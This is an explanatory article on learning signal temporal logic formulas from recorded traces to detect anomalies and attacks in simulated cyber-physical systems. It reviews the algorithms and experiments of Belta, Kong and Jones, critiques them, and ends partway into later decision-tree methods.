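# Learning temporal logic formulas from data to detect anomalies: the work of Calin Belta, Zhaodan Kong and Austin Jones

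## What did Belta, Kong and Jones want to learn from data?

Between 2014 and 2017, Calin Belta, Zhaodan Kong and Austin Jones developed algorithms that detect anomalies by learning a logical formula for a system's normal behaviour over time from recordings of the system. A recording that violates the formula counts as anomalous. Such a formula might state that a train which brakes at 50 km/h within 500 m of the platform will stop between 30 and 50 seconds later. Learning these formulas automatically from recordings is called temporal logic inference. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that checks systems against mathematical specifications, usually start with a formula and check whether a system obeys it, whereas inference starts with recordings and finds a formula that fits them.

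Belta, a control engineer, was a professor at Boston University (an associate professor until 2015). His group's *People* page lists Kong as a postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2014 and Jones as a doctoral student from 2011 to 2015. Three papers describe their work. Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), including Ana Medina Ayala and Ebru Aydin Gol, two more of Belta's doctoral students, presented *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* at HSCC, a conference on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour. Jones, Kong and Belta (2014) followed with *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* in December of that year. *Temporal Logics for Learning and Detection of Anomalous Behavior*, a journal article by Kong, Jones and Belta (2017), gives the fullest account.

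### Detecting attacks without a model

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by networked computers, such as a power grid or a train with electronic brakes. It can fail by itself, and because of the network an outsider can also make it fail, as the Stuxnet malware did to industrial control systems. Earlier research on detecting such attacks mostly assumed that the designers had a linear mathematical model of the physical process and knew it was correct. Kong and colleagues thought this assumption was unrealistic for large systems, and even more so for systems that include people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. They wanted a method that needs only traces, which are recordings of one or more measured quantities over time, such as a train's speed or a ship's position.

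The running example in Jones and colleagues shows why traces alone are hard to work with. A simulated train has three cars, each with its own brakes. Each brake engages after a random delay once the speed passes 28.5 m/s, and releases after another random delay once the speed has fallen to 20 m/s. The speed swings up and down, and the sensor adds noise. An attacker can disable one, two or all three brakes. Anyone looking at the plots can see at once which runs are wrong, but the difference is hard to put into numbers because normal runs vary so much that one train may be speeding up at the same moment another is braking.

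The usual anomaly detectors handle this with features. An expert picks some numbers that summarise a trace (how often the speed oscillates, say), each trace becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the detector fits a surface that separates normal points from anomalous ones. Belta, Kong and Jones objected that a surface in a space of many dimensions means little to the people who have to act on it. In 2017 Kong and colleagues added that even experts in the relevant field struggle to interpret such a surface, whereas anybody with basic knowledge of temporal logic can read a formula. They cited a source for the first claim and gave examples for the second, but did not test either kind of classifier with operators.

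### The language of the formulas

The first temporal logics date from the late 1970s and dealt with signals that are simply true or false at each tick of a clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) came later, from work on analogue circuits, and allows statements about real-valued quantities in continuous time. Its smallest statements are comparisons with a threshold, such as v < 30 for a speed v. "Not", "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them, and two operators place them in time:

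- F[a,b) φ, read "eventually φ", is true at time t if φ holds at some moment from t + a up to, but excluding, t + b.
- G[a,b) φ, read "always φ", is true at time t if φ holds at every moment of that interval.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. Full STL has one more operator, "until", which the 2017 paper leaves out, partly because it can be hard to interpret.

Jones and colleagues wrote down one formula that their healthy trains satisfy:

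F[0,100)( F[0,10)(v > 25) ∧ G[0,30)(v < 30) )

The outer F means that the rest of the formula must hold from some moment in the first 100 seconds. The speed must exceed 25 m/s at some point in the 10 seconds after that moment and stay below 30 m/s for the full 30 seconds after it. The formula doesn't fix the moment, so two trains that brake at different times can both satisfy it. This handles the variation that makes second-by-second comparison useless.

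A template is an STL formula with its numbers left blank. For example, F[0,τ)(v < π) has two blanks, a time bound named τ and a threshold named π. Setting τ = 60 and π = 24.9 gives an ordinary STL formula.

The second complaint was that existing methods for learning formulas from data only filled in the blanks in a template. Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), who introduced templates for STL in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, took a template and a trace and computed all the parameter values for which the trace satisfies the formula. One of their templates described recovery from a disturbance. Whenever the signal rises to p or above, it must come back below p within a certain time and stay there for a certain time. On this template, their exact method exceeded its ten-minute limit with a trace of only 32 samples, while an approximate search handled 1,024.

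Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, fitted parameters in a loop. For an automatic transmission, the designer might supply the template "speed never exceeds π₁ and engine revolutions never exceed π₂". The algorithm finds the tightest values that fit the simulations so far, then searches for a new simulation that violates the resulting formula. If it finds one, it adds it to the set and fits the values again, repeating until the search finds no violation. The method found a bug in an industrial engine model, which a designer confirmed. It requires both a template and a system, or a model of one, that can be run at will. Yang, Hoxha and Fainekos (2012), in *Querying Parametric Temporal Logic Properties on Embedded Systems*, also searched for parameter ranges for a given template.

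A designer who supplies the template decides in advance what kind of property can be found. Kong and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the template may describe behaviour the system cannot achieve, or omit something basic about the system, and that fitting the template to data cannot correct either mistake. This is a handicap in detecting attacks, because nobody can list beforehand every way in which a healthy system differs from a tampered one. Asarin and colleagues had earlier called a search over templates "a more ambitious goal" and warned that the number of combinations would explode unless the search was limited to a small class. Belta's group took up that goal and kept the search manageable by considering only a restricted family of templates.

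### Measuring how well a trace fits

A search needs to know whether it is getting closer, and a verdict of true or false gives no hint of that. Belta's group therefore relied on the robustness degree, an existing measure whose sign tells whether a trace satisfies a formula and whose size tells by what margin. The rules build it up from the parts of the formula:

- for v < c the robustness at a given moment is c − v, and for v > c it is v − c;
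- for "A and B" it is the smaller of the two values, for "A or B" the larger;
- for G it is the minimum over the time interval, for F the maximum.

"And" and "always" are only as safe as their weakest point, hence the minimum. "Or" and "eventually" need a single success, hence the maximum.

One example uses two short traces of a train's speed in m/s, sampled once a second, and the formulas "eventually below 24.9" and "always below 30", which both cover all five samples.

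| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First train, speed** | 22 | 26 | 28 | 24 | 21 | |
| 24.9 − speed | 2.9 | −1.1 | −3.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | maximum: 3.9 |
| 30 − speed | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | minimum: 2 |
| **Second train, speed** | 26 | 28 | 29 | 31 | 32 | |
| 24.9 − speed | −1.1 | −3.1 | −4.1 | −6.1 | −7.1 | maximum: −1.1 |
| 30 − speed | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | minimum: −2 |

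The robustness of the conjunction is the smaller of the two formulas' robustness values, so it is 2 for the first train and −2 for the second. The first train satisfies the conjunction, and would still satisfy it if every reading were off by less than 2 m/s. The second train violates it, and its readings would have to change by at least 2 m/s before it could satisfy it. When the robustness is close to zero, a little sensor noise could change whether a train satisfies the formula.

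Robustness is a cautious estimate, so a trace may be further from changing its verdict than its robustness indicates. The value also depends on how one writes the formula. Kong and colleagues give the example of "always at least 1 and always below 1" and "always at least 2 and always below 2". No signal can satisfy either formula, so the two are equivalent, yet a signal that stays at 0 has robustness −1 for the first and −2 for the second.

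Robustness guides the search, but the final score is the misclassification rate, the fraction of traces that the formula classifies wrongly. These errors are false alarms, which are normal traces that the formula rejects, and missed detections, which are anomalous traces that it accepts. With 4 false alarms and 6 missed detections among 100 traces, the rate is 0.10. The rate weighs both errors equally, although stopping a healthy train and overlooking disabled brakes have very different consequences. When anomalies are rare, even a useless formula can have a low rate. If 5 traces in 100 come from attacks, a formula that accepts every trace scores 0.05 but detects none of them.

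### Stray cattle and a gap in a fence

The first paper focused more on causes than on attacks. In its example, a rancher uses GPS tags to track his cattle as he drives them to new pasture. Most arrive, but some end up on a neighbour's land, so there must be a breach somewhere in a long fence. He might be able to locate it using a formula that describes how the strays move.

Kong and colleagues simulated 600 tracks, each recording an animal's x and y coordinates, speed and heading, and labelled them by where the animal ended up. They looked for a formula of the form "at some time, if the cause occurs, then the effect follows". This form is logically weak, because an "if" statement is also true whenever its condition is false. The algorithm learned the effect first, from the second half of each track. It tried the 16 single-condition templates, each combining one of the four variables, F or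 G, and "below" or "above" a threshold. Two of them, both using the y coordinate, separated the strays without error, and the algorithm chose "y stays below 47.56 m for 3.02 minutes". This fits the map, where the neighbour's field ends at y = 45 and the new pasture begins at y = 60.

To find the cause, the algorithm used the whole tracks again, and no single condition classified them all correctly. The best one, "y always below a threshold", had a misclassification rate of 0.008, or about five tracks. Adding a condition on x removed these errors. The complete formula means that at some time in the first 12 minutes, if x is at least 25.00 m for 0.65 minutes and y is below 58.99 m for 8 minutes, then y will be below 47.56 m from 8.98 to 12 minutes later. In the simulation, the area beside the breach had its left edge at x = 25 and its upper edge at y = 60. Although the algorithm had been given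 no information that there was a breach, it came within about a metre of both edges in roughly 16 minutes of computing.

That result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers had built the breach into the simulation, and they scored the formula on the same tracks from which the algorithm had learned it. The formula leaves out the area's right and lower edges because it did not need them. The starting error was also fairly low. Half of the 16 effect templates scored exactly 0.140, which is probably what a formula gets by treating all tracks alike, so the algorithm had to reduce the error from 14 percent rather than 50.

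The second study used 600 simulated traces of a synthetic gene network designed so that one protein, tetR, suppresses the production of another, RFP. The learned formula agrees with this design. It links a tetR level of at least 23,209 for 340 time units to an RFP level that stays below 13,479 between 188 and 323 time units later.

Kong and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first algorithm to learn both the template of an STL formula and the numbers in it. The user still had to specify where in a trace the causes end and the effects begin. In both studies, Kong and colleagues put that point at the middle of each trace.

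### Three tasks

By 2017 Kong and colleagues had dropped the cause-and-effect form, so they no longer had to choose a cut. They now wanted one formula for normal behaviour, and they set three tasks that differ in what the learner is given.

In the first problem, which Belta, Kong and Jones call anomaly learning, every trace has a label from an expert or a database that marks it as normal or anomalous. The algorithm looks for the formula with the lowest misclassification rate. Their example is a harbour where most ships sail through a narrow passage to the port, while a few turn aside to an island or loiter near a ferry.

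The second task, anomaly detection, has the same aim, but the traces are not labelled as normal or anomalous, so the algorithm cannot compute the rate it must minimise. Jones and colleagues, who had set this task in 2014, made it manageable by assuming that attacks are rare, so most traces show normal behaviour, and that a system under attack behaves visibly differently. They noted that without the second assumption, no classifier could separate normal traces from anomalous ones.

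The third task is for systems so new that no recordings exist. Labelled traces arrive one at a time, and the algorithm revises its current formula with each one. Nobody had yet attempted this for formulas whose template is also unknown. Kong and colleagues left a fourth task, revising a formula as unlabelled traces arrive, to later work because they judged it too difficult.

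## How does their algorithm find a formula?

The algorithms for all three tasks search the same family of templates, which Belta, Kong and Jones named inference parametric signal temporal logic, or iPSTL. Two rules generate the family:

- A template has the form F[τ₁,τ₂) φ, an outer "eventually" around an inner part φ.
- The inner part is F[τ₁,τ₂) ℓ, or G[τ₁,τ₂) ℓ, or two smaller inner parts joined by ∧ or ∨. Here ℓ compares a single variable with a threshold, as in y < π or y ≥ π.

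Every F and G has its own time bounds, and every comparison has its own threshold. The family has no "not" operator because "not below π" means the same as "at least π".

For the harbour, Kong and colleagues wrote out by hand the kind of formula they hoped to learn:

F[0,590)( G[0,200)(y ≥ 20) ∧ G[0,200)(y < 35) ∧ F[0,350)(x < 25) )

At some moment in the first 590 time units, a normal ship begins a stretch of 200 units in which its y coordinate stays between 20 and 35, and within 350 units of that moment its x coordinate falls below 25. The y thresholds are the edges of the narrow passage, and x = 25 is the right-hand edge of the port. A ship that turns aside to the island violates the conditions on y, while one that loiters near the ferry and heads back out to sea violates the condition on x.

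Because each comparison involves only one variable, the formulas can describe rectangles but not circles or slanted edges. In the cattle example, Kong and colleagues first wrote the cause as "within a certain distance of the breach" and then had to replace the circle with a box made of four thresholds. A G also cannot contain an F, so no template can state that a train's speed always drops again within 20 seconds, even though healthy trains brake repeatedly. A chain of F conditions with staggered intervals can approximate this, but it makes the formula longer. According to *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), all such methods for signal temporal logic either needed templates from the user or learned only from "very restricted syntactic fragments".

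### From strict templates to loose ones

The search needs some way to tell which template to try after a bad one. Belta's group ordered the templates by the traces they admit. Template A is at least as strict as template B if, whatever numbers fill the blanks, every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. Two facts supply most of the ordering:

- "A and B" is stricter than A, and A is stricter than "A or B".
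- G ℓ is stricter than F ℓ over the same interval, because a condition that always holds also holds at some moment.

The comparison assumes that both formulas use the same numbers. A train travelling at a steady 25 m/s satisfies "always below 30" but not "eventually below 20", so the first formula is not stricter than the second. Many pairs of templates have no order between them, such as one about x and another about y.

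The ordered templates form a directed graph without loops, with an arrow from each template to the looser ones above it. "False", which no trace satisfies, is at the bottom, and "true", which every trace satisfies, is at the top. The graph is infinite because one can always add another condition, so the algorithm builds only a small piece and extends it when the templates in that piece perform badly. The algorithm moves up to a looser template if a formula rejects too many normal traces, and down to a stricter one if it accepts too many anomalies.

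Kong and colleagues claimed in 2014 that such a move produces a formula that fits the data at least as well as the old one. If the allowed range of thresholds is wide enough, some threshold makes the added condition irrelevant, so the new formula classifies the data just as the old one did. The algorithm may not find thresholds that improve the fit.

### The corrected theorem

The 2014 paper also contained a theorem linking the ordering to robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula. The theorem stated that φ₁ is at least as strict as φ₂ exactly when no trace has a higher robustness for φ₁ than for φ₂. This is false. In 2017, Kong and colleagues gave a counterexample and replaced robustness in the theorem with signed distance.

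Signed distance measures how far a trace is from the nearest trace that differs from it in whether it satisfies the formula. The distance between two traces is the largest gap between them at any moment. Signed distance is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates the formula. Unlike robustness, it does not depend on how the formula is written.

The counterexample uses the two impossible formulas from the discussion of robustness above. Let φ₁ be "always at least 1 and always below 1", and let φ₂ be the same with 2 in place of 1. No trace satisfies φ₁, so it is trivially true that every trace satisfying φ₁ also satisfies φ₂, and φ₁ counts as at least as strict. Now take a trace that stays at 0:

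| Formula | "At least" part | "Below" part | Robustness (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| φ₂ | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 |

By the old theorem, the value for φ₁ should be no higher than the value for φ₂, but −1 is higher than −2. Signed distance avoids this problem. No trace satisfies either formula, so the distance is measured to an empty set. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses the convention that this distance is infinite, so both signed distances are −∞.

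Formulas that every signal satisfies can cause trouble too. Fainekos and Pappas give the example "always (at least 0 or at most 0)". A signal that stays at 0 has robustness 0 for this formula, even though no disturbance could make the signal violate it. The same signal has robustness 5 for the stricter formula "always below 5".

The error did little harm to the search. When the algorithm adds a condition with "and", robustness becomes the minimum of two values, so it cannot rise. When it adds one with "or", robustness becomes the maximum, so it cannot fall. The old theorem therefore holds for these steps, but it fails for pairs of formulas that are related in meaning but not in wording.

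Belta's group kept robustness for the computations because nobody can calculate the signed distance for most real systems. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the two measures agree when a trace satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", or violates one built only from "or" and "eventually". Most iPSTL formulas mix the two kinds of operators, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Learning from labelled traces

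For the first task the user supplies traces labelled normal or anomalous, a list of variables, an acceptable misclassification rate, and a maximum length for the formula. Length here means the number of thresholds. The 2017 algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It writes down every template with one threshold. Each variable gives four (F or G, "below" or "at least"), so a ship's x and y coordinates give eight. It puts them in random order, as it knows nothing yet about how well they perform.
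2. It takes the templates in turn and looks for the numbers that give each the lowest cost. If a formula's misclassification rate is acceptable, the algorithm returns that formula and stops.
3. If none is good enough, it discards a fixed number of the templates with the highest costs.
4. It extends the survivors by joining them to one-threshold templates that performed well, using "and" or "or".
5. It ranks the new templates by the average cost of their parents, lowest first, and goes back to step 2.

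If the algorithm reaches the maximum length without success, it returns the formula with the lowest cost. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024), the usual design is still an outer search for the structure with an inner search for the numbers.

The choice in step 4 depends on which error is more common. If missed detections outnumber false alarms, the formula is too loose and needs an "and". If false alarms are more common, it is too strict and needs an "or". Kong and colleagues reverse this rule when they describe the step in their 2017 paper, prescribing "or" for too many missed detections. That contradicts their own definitions and the pseudocode for their online algorithm, which states the rule correctly.

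Pruning is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. The four variables in the cattle study gave 16 one-threshold templates, which form 120 pairs, each of which can be joined by "and" or "or". But pruning may discard a condition that is nearly useless alone and valuable in combination with another. When Kong and colleagues looked for the cause of the straying, the condition on x that later removed the last errors had a misclassification rate of 0.138 by itself, barely better than the 0.140 of the many uninformative templates. It survived pruning only because it ranked third among the 16.

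#### The cost of a formula

To guide the search for numbers, Kong and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with a cost based on robustness:

cost = average of max(0, ε − p·r) + λ × length

where r is the robustness of a trace, and p is 1 for a normal trace and −1 for an anomalous one. The expression inside the average is the hinge loss, a standard penalty in machine learning. It is zero for a trace on the correct side of the line by at least a small margin ε, and otherwise it grows with the distance to that margin. The constant λ sets the price of each additional threshold. Without that price a formula could grow until it was as complicated as the data it describes.

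Take three trains, a formula with two thresholds, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 (the values are only for illustration):

| Train | p | r | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Attacked, narrowly rejected | −1 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Attacked, wrongly accepted | −1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The average loss is about 0.553 and the length penalty is 0.1, for a cost of 0.653. If a change in the numbers lowers the third train's robustness to 0.2 and leaves the others alone, its loss falls to 0.3 and the cost to 0.22. The misclassification rate is still one in three, but the lower cost indicates that the search is going in the right direction. A third threshold would add 0.05 to the cost, so it would have to cut the average loss by more than that to be worth including.

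The numbers that give the lowest cost may not give the fewest misclassifications. With the same ε, one trace misclassified by a margin of 10 adds more to the cost than 16 traces misclassified by 0.5 each. The cost also depends on the choice of units. For a formula about both position and speed, computing robustness involves comparing a margin in metres with one in metres per second, and measuring position in kilometres instead could change which is smaller.

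#### Finding the numbers

For each template, the algorithm minimises the cost by simulated annealing, a kind of random search. It changes the template's numbers at random, keeps changes that lower the cost, and occasionally accepts one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. A "temperature" that falls during the search makes the changes gradually smaller. In the 2014 version, the search for a new template starts from the numbers found for its parents.

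Kong and colleagues rejected the simpler method of finding each number in the template by repeatedly halving an interval. That method would work for robustness, which only rises or only falls as one number increases, but they were minimising a loss. Raising the threshold π in v < π raises every train's robustness, which helps with normal trains and hurts with attacked ones, so the total loss may fall at first and then rise.

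Annealing converges in probability to the best numbers, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that no proof shows how fast it converges or how far the result is from the best after a given number of steps. A template may therefore score poorly because it is wrong or because the search stopped too early, and the algorithm prunes it in either case. Both the annealing and the initial order are random, so two runs on the same traces may return different formulas.

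Kong and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to search over templates grows as W·2^|V| without pruning and W·|V|² with it, where W is the maximum length and |V| the number of variables. Their estimate for the search over numbers is W·n²m·log M, with M traces, n reductions of the temperature and m samples at each temperature. The logarithm is hard to believe, because the search minimizes an average over all M traces and has to calculate a robustness value for each one. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count n²m robustness calculations for each template and each trace, which makes the work proportional to M. With n = m = 15, the values they use for the harbour, each template and trace requires 3,375 calculations, or 2.7 million for eight templates and 100 traces.

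### Learning without labels

Without labels the algorithm can't compute the hinge loss, so Jones and colleagues borrowed an objective from the one-class support vector machine. This method takes unlabelled points and draws a boundary around most of them. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, described the aim as finding a simple region such that a new point falls outside it with a probability no greater than ν, a number fixed in advance. In the version for formulas, ν is the assumed upper bound on the probability that a trace comes from an attack. The algorithm minimises

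tightness penalty + (sum of slacks) / (νN) − gap

over N traces. The gap is the separation between traces that count as normal and traces that count as anomalous. Every trace should satisfy the formula with a robustness of at least half the gap, and its slack is the amount by which it falls short. Small slacks mean that the formula accepts most traces, in keeping with the assumption that attacks are rare. A large gap means that the traces it rejects are clearly different.

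Suppose that nine out of ten traces have robustness 2, the tenth has −3, and ν is 0.1, so that νN = 1. This example ignores the tightness penalty. With a gap of 0, only the tenth trace has slack, which is 3, so the objective is 3. With a gap of 4, each trace needs a robustness of at least 2. The tenth is the only one that falls short, with a slack of 5, so the objective is 5 − 4 = 1. With a gap of 6, all ten traces fall short of the required 3 and their slacks add up to 15, so the objective rises to 15 − 6 = 9. The best gap is therefore 4, which separates the tenth trace from the other nine.

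But loosening the formula also lowers the objective. If the formula is "eventually v < π", raising π by 100 adds 100 to every robustness value. The nine traces now have 102 and the tenth has 97. With a gap of 204, only the tenth trace needs slack, which is 5, and the objective drops from 1 to −199. The formula now accepts every trace, so it can't detect anomalies. The tightness penalty is meant to prevent this.

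Jones and colleagues compute the penalty from the numbers in the formula, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They penalise a high π in a condition "below π" and a low π in a condition "at least π". They also penalise intervals that start late, because they want formulas that can raise an alarm early. They then average these values and multiply the average by a constant. The penalty roughly measures how much a formula accepts. It ignores the end of each interval, and it is the same for "A and B" as for "A or B" when their numbers match, although "A or B" accepts more.

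The role of ν also changes a little. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, a standard implementation of the original method, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training errors. In the objective for formulas, widening the gap by 1 improves the gap term by 1 but adds only a half to the slack of each trace that falls short of the desired margin. For a fixed formula, widening the gap therefore improves the objective until a fraction 2ν of the traces falls short, which is a fifth of them when ν is 0.1. Some of those traces may still satisfy the formula, but by less than the desired margin.

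The rest of the procedure follows the labelled version, except that it stops when the objective is low enough. It is unclear how to choose between "and" and "or" in this version. The labelled version bases that choice on counts of missed detections and false alarms, which are impossible to obtain without labels, and Jones and colleagues mention only "logical rules" for extending the templates.

### Learning as traces arrive

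For the third task, Kong and colleagues keep a pool of candidate formulas, at least as many as there are one-threshold templates, so that no simple condition is missing at the outset. A short run of annealing gives each candidate its first numbers. From then on, each new labelled trace prompts a small correction. If a candidate classifies the trace correctly with the margin ε to spare, its numbers stay as they are. Otherwise the algorithm changes them by

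η × p × (rate of change of robustness with respect to the numbers)

where η is the step size. Suppose a candidate is "eventually v < 24" and a normal train arrives whose lowest speed was 24.5. Its robustness is −0.5. Robustness rises one for one with the threshold, so with η = 0.2 the threshold moves to 24.2. If the next train is an attacked one that slowed to 24.0, the formula wrongly accepts it, and the threshold moves back to 24.0.

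The algorithm starts with large steps and shrinks them by a constant factor after each trace. In the harbour study the factor was 0.995 and the steps shrank from 0.2 to 0.01, which takes about 600 traces if nothing interrupts the decline. Time bounds are harder to correct in this way than thresholds. The robustness of "eventually v < π" depends only on the moment when the train is slowest. Unless that moment is at the edge of the interval, making the interval slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the robustness, so its rate of change with respect to the time bounds is zero.

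Under mild assumptions, these corrections find suitable numbers for a template if such numbers exist. If the template is wrong, the formula stops improving. The algorithm therefore checks its candidates at regular intervals against the traces stored so far and combines the best ones in pairs, using "and" if missed detections outnumber false alarms and "or" otherwise. It removes redundant parts and keeps the learned numbers in the new formula. The offline algorithm adds one threshold at a time, whereas this one can join two long formulas in a single step. In the worst case, the longest formula has 2^(k−1) thresholds after k rounds, or 512 after ten. Kong and colleagues consider this unlikely, and the user can limit the length by running the rounds less often.

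The online method needs far less computation for each trace. With eight candidates, it calculates eight robustness values when a trace arrives, plus two for each number it has to correct. Annealing at the harbour setting would need 3,375 robustness values for each template.

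## How well did the formulas detect anomalies, and what did later methods improve?

Belta, Kong and Jones tried their method on three simulated systems. Two tests, from 2014, used unlabelled traces, and the third, from 2017, used labelled ones.

### A drifting signal and a train without brakes

Jones and colleagues began with a system that has only one quantity, y. In normal operation y grows by about 3 percent a second, under attack it shrinks at the same rate, and noise disturbs it in both cases. Without noise, a run that starts at 1 would reach about 1.09 after three seconds if it is healthy and 0.91 if it is under attack. They simulated 200 runs. The algorithm learned from 100 of them, including 4 attacks, and the other 100, including 7 attacks, served as a test. After 130 seconds of computing it returned

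F[0,3)( G[0.5,2)(y > 0.9634) )

The formula requires y to stay above 0.9634 from 0.5 to 2 seconds after some moment in the first three seconds. It made no errors on the runs it was learned from and one on the test runs, where an attack satisfied the formula with a robustness of only 0.0018.

The misclassification rate on the test runs is therefore 0.01, which makes the formula look a little better than it is, because a formula that accepted every run would score 0.07. The formula missed one of the seven attacks, a miss rate of 14 percent, but with so few attacks the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from below 1 percent to almost 60 percent. The evidence on false alarms is stronger, since the formula accepted all 93 healthy test runs.

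For the second system, the three-car train, Jones and colleagues simulated 43 healthy runs and 7 in which the attacker had disabled all the brakes. In 154 seconds the algorithm found a formula that requires the speed to fall below 24.9 m/s and to exceed 17.66 m/s within certain time windows, and this formula classified all 50 runs correctly. But the algorithm had learned the formula from these same runs, and there was no separate test set. The attacks were also the most drastic available. Jones and colleagues left out attacks on one or two brakes, which are presumably harder to detect because the train can still slow down. The 2017 article repeats the train result without adding new runs.

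### Raising the alarm during a run

A detector is more useful if it can warn people before a run ends. Jones and colleagues built a simple online monitor that recalculates the robustness as the run proceeds, using only the part of the formula it can check against the readings so far. In the drifting system, the robustness starts positive in every run, then rises in healthy runs and steadily falls in attacked ones.

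The results for the train are less clear-cut. Many healthy runs start with negative robustness, because a train can't satisfy "eventually below 24.9" until it has slowed down. Their robustness rises over time, while that of most attacked runs stays low and falls further. By 40 seconds into the 100-second runs, five of the seven attacked runs were clearly distinguishable from the healthy ones.

Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that such monitors can give early warning. But they did not set an alarm threshold, so they could not count false alarms or measure delays. An alarm that went off at any negative value would stop many healthy trains in the opening seconds, and one that waited 40 seconds would still miss two attacks at that point. The researchers called the first version of the monitor "rudimentary" and left a rigorous one to later work.

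### Ships in a harbour

For the labelled test, Kong and colleagues simulated ships that move at constant speed and steer by turning, and added noise to their recorded positions. The offline algorithm received 50 normal tracks, 25 of ships that turn aside to the island and 25 of ships that loiter near the ferry. It returned

F[0,320)( G[28,227)(y > 21.73) ∧ G[308,313)(x < 34.51) )

As in the formula written by hand, the condition on y rules out visits to the island, and the condition on x rules out a return to sea. The computation took 1,313 seconds, and Kong and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 0.0950. This cannot be the rate on the 100 training tracks, because each error there would add 0.01. It could mean 19 errors in 200 tracks or 190 in 2,000, but they do not state which tracks they counted.

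The online algorithm drew its tracks one at a time from a pool of 2,000, half of them normal. Its final formula again has one "always" condition on each coordinate, with similar thresholds (19.88 for y and 34.08 for x) but very different time windows. The condition on x, for example, covers 205 time units instead of 5. The formula misclassified 177 tracks in the whole pool, an error rate of 0.0885. The error rate fell overall as tracks arrived, but not steadily. Learning took 648 seconds, or 996 with the repeated scoring that Kong and colleagues needed to graph the error rate over time. The online method handled twenty times as many tracks in half the time, with a similar error rate.

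Since half the ships were anomalous, a formula that accepted every ship would have scored 0.5, so both formulas could clearly distinguish some anomalous ships from normal ones. But either rate may have been measured on tracks the algorithm had already seen. Kong and colleagues also do not divide the errors into false alarms and missed detections, so a harbour authority could not tell how many of the 177 were smugglers.

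All three systems were simulations, and the two unlabelled tests contained a total of 18 attacks. For each experiment, Belta, Kong and Jones also report the formula from only one run of a random search. Most importantly, they never ran another detector on the same traces, so their experiments can't show how much accuracy, if any, one loses by using a readable formula.

### Criticism from Belta's own group

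Belta helped make the first attempt to replace the search, in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016). He and his colleagues credited Kong's group with the first algorithm to learn both the template and its numbers, but raised two objections to it.

One problem is the amount of computation needed to find the numbers. Each condition has a threshold and two time bounds, so a formula with five conditions has at least 15 numbers, and the annealing has to adjust them all together. The search gets harder with each round, as the formula becomes detailed enough to be useful.

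The other objection is that moving along the graph of templates doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If a formula wrongly rejects ten normal ships, adding another condition with "or" may make it accept those ten, but it may also make it accept fifteen smugglers. The 2014 argument that a move need not worsen the fit helps only if the annealing finds the right numbers for the new formula.

Bombara and colleagues turned to decision trees, which sort traces by asking one question at a time. Each question is a simple condition, F or G applied to one comparison, so it never has more than three numbers. Suppose 50 normal and 50 anomalous ships arrive at a question. Assigning them all to one class would give an error rate of 0.5. A candidate condition divides them as follows:

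| | Normal | Anomalous | Errors if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the condition | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Violate it | 2 | 38 | 2 |

The errors drop to 14 in 100, a gain of 0.36. The algorithm looks for the condition and numbers with the largest gain, then repeats the search on each of the two groups. The actual method weights each ship by its robustness, so the gain changes smoothly as the numbers change, which makes the search easier. The faster of the two versions tested stops splitting a group once more than 97.5 percent of it belongs to one class or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

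The finished tree translates into a formula. Each path that ends in "normal" becomes a series of conditions joined by "and", with "not" before each condition that is false on that path, and "or" joins the paths. One tree for the harbour first tests whether x stays at or below 18 late in the track, which means that the ship has reached port. A ship that passes this test is classified as normal if y stayed above 22 earlier in the track. Ships that fail the first test go through up to three more.

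Bombara and colleagues tested the trees on Kong's 2,000 ship tracks by cross-validation. They split the tracks into five parts, learned a tree from four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The mean misclassification rate was 0.0040, or about 8 errors in 2,000, and each split took about 16 minutes. They described this as a 20-fold improvement for a similar amount of computing.

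They cautioned that the two methods search different families of formulas, so one can compare the error rates but not the formulas. Some of the gain may come from using longer formulas, since the tree they print for this version has six conditions and Kong's formulas have two. The two methods also ran on different computers. However, the trees were scored on tracks that were not used to train them, which is a harder test than the one used for the online algorithm. The gap between 8 errors and 177 is too large for these differences in testing to explain.

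A second version of the trees allowed nested conditions, such as "at every moment of the interval, x falls below the threshold within 20 seconds", which the older family could not express. Nesting did not improve the results for the ships, where the mean error rate was 0.007 and each split took about four hours. Bombara and colleagues also simulated a car engine's fuel control system 1,200 times, with sensor faults that began at random moments in half of the runs. The simple conditions gave an error rate of 0.035 and took 18 minutes per split, while the nested ones gave 0.054 and took 15 hours. Every condition in the nested formula they printed was equivalent to a simple one, so they suspected that the larger family was needlessly complicated for this problem. The two versions used different optimisation methods, which may account for part of the difference.

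### From trees to neural networks

In 2021, Bombara and Belta developed a version of the trees that can also learn online. Erfan Aasi, another of Belta's doctoral students, worked with him and others on boosted trees, which combine several small trees, with later ones focusing on the traces that earlier ones misclassified.

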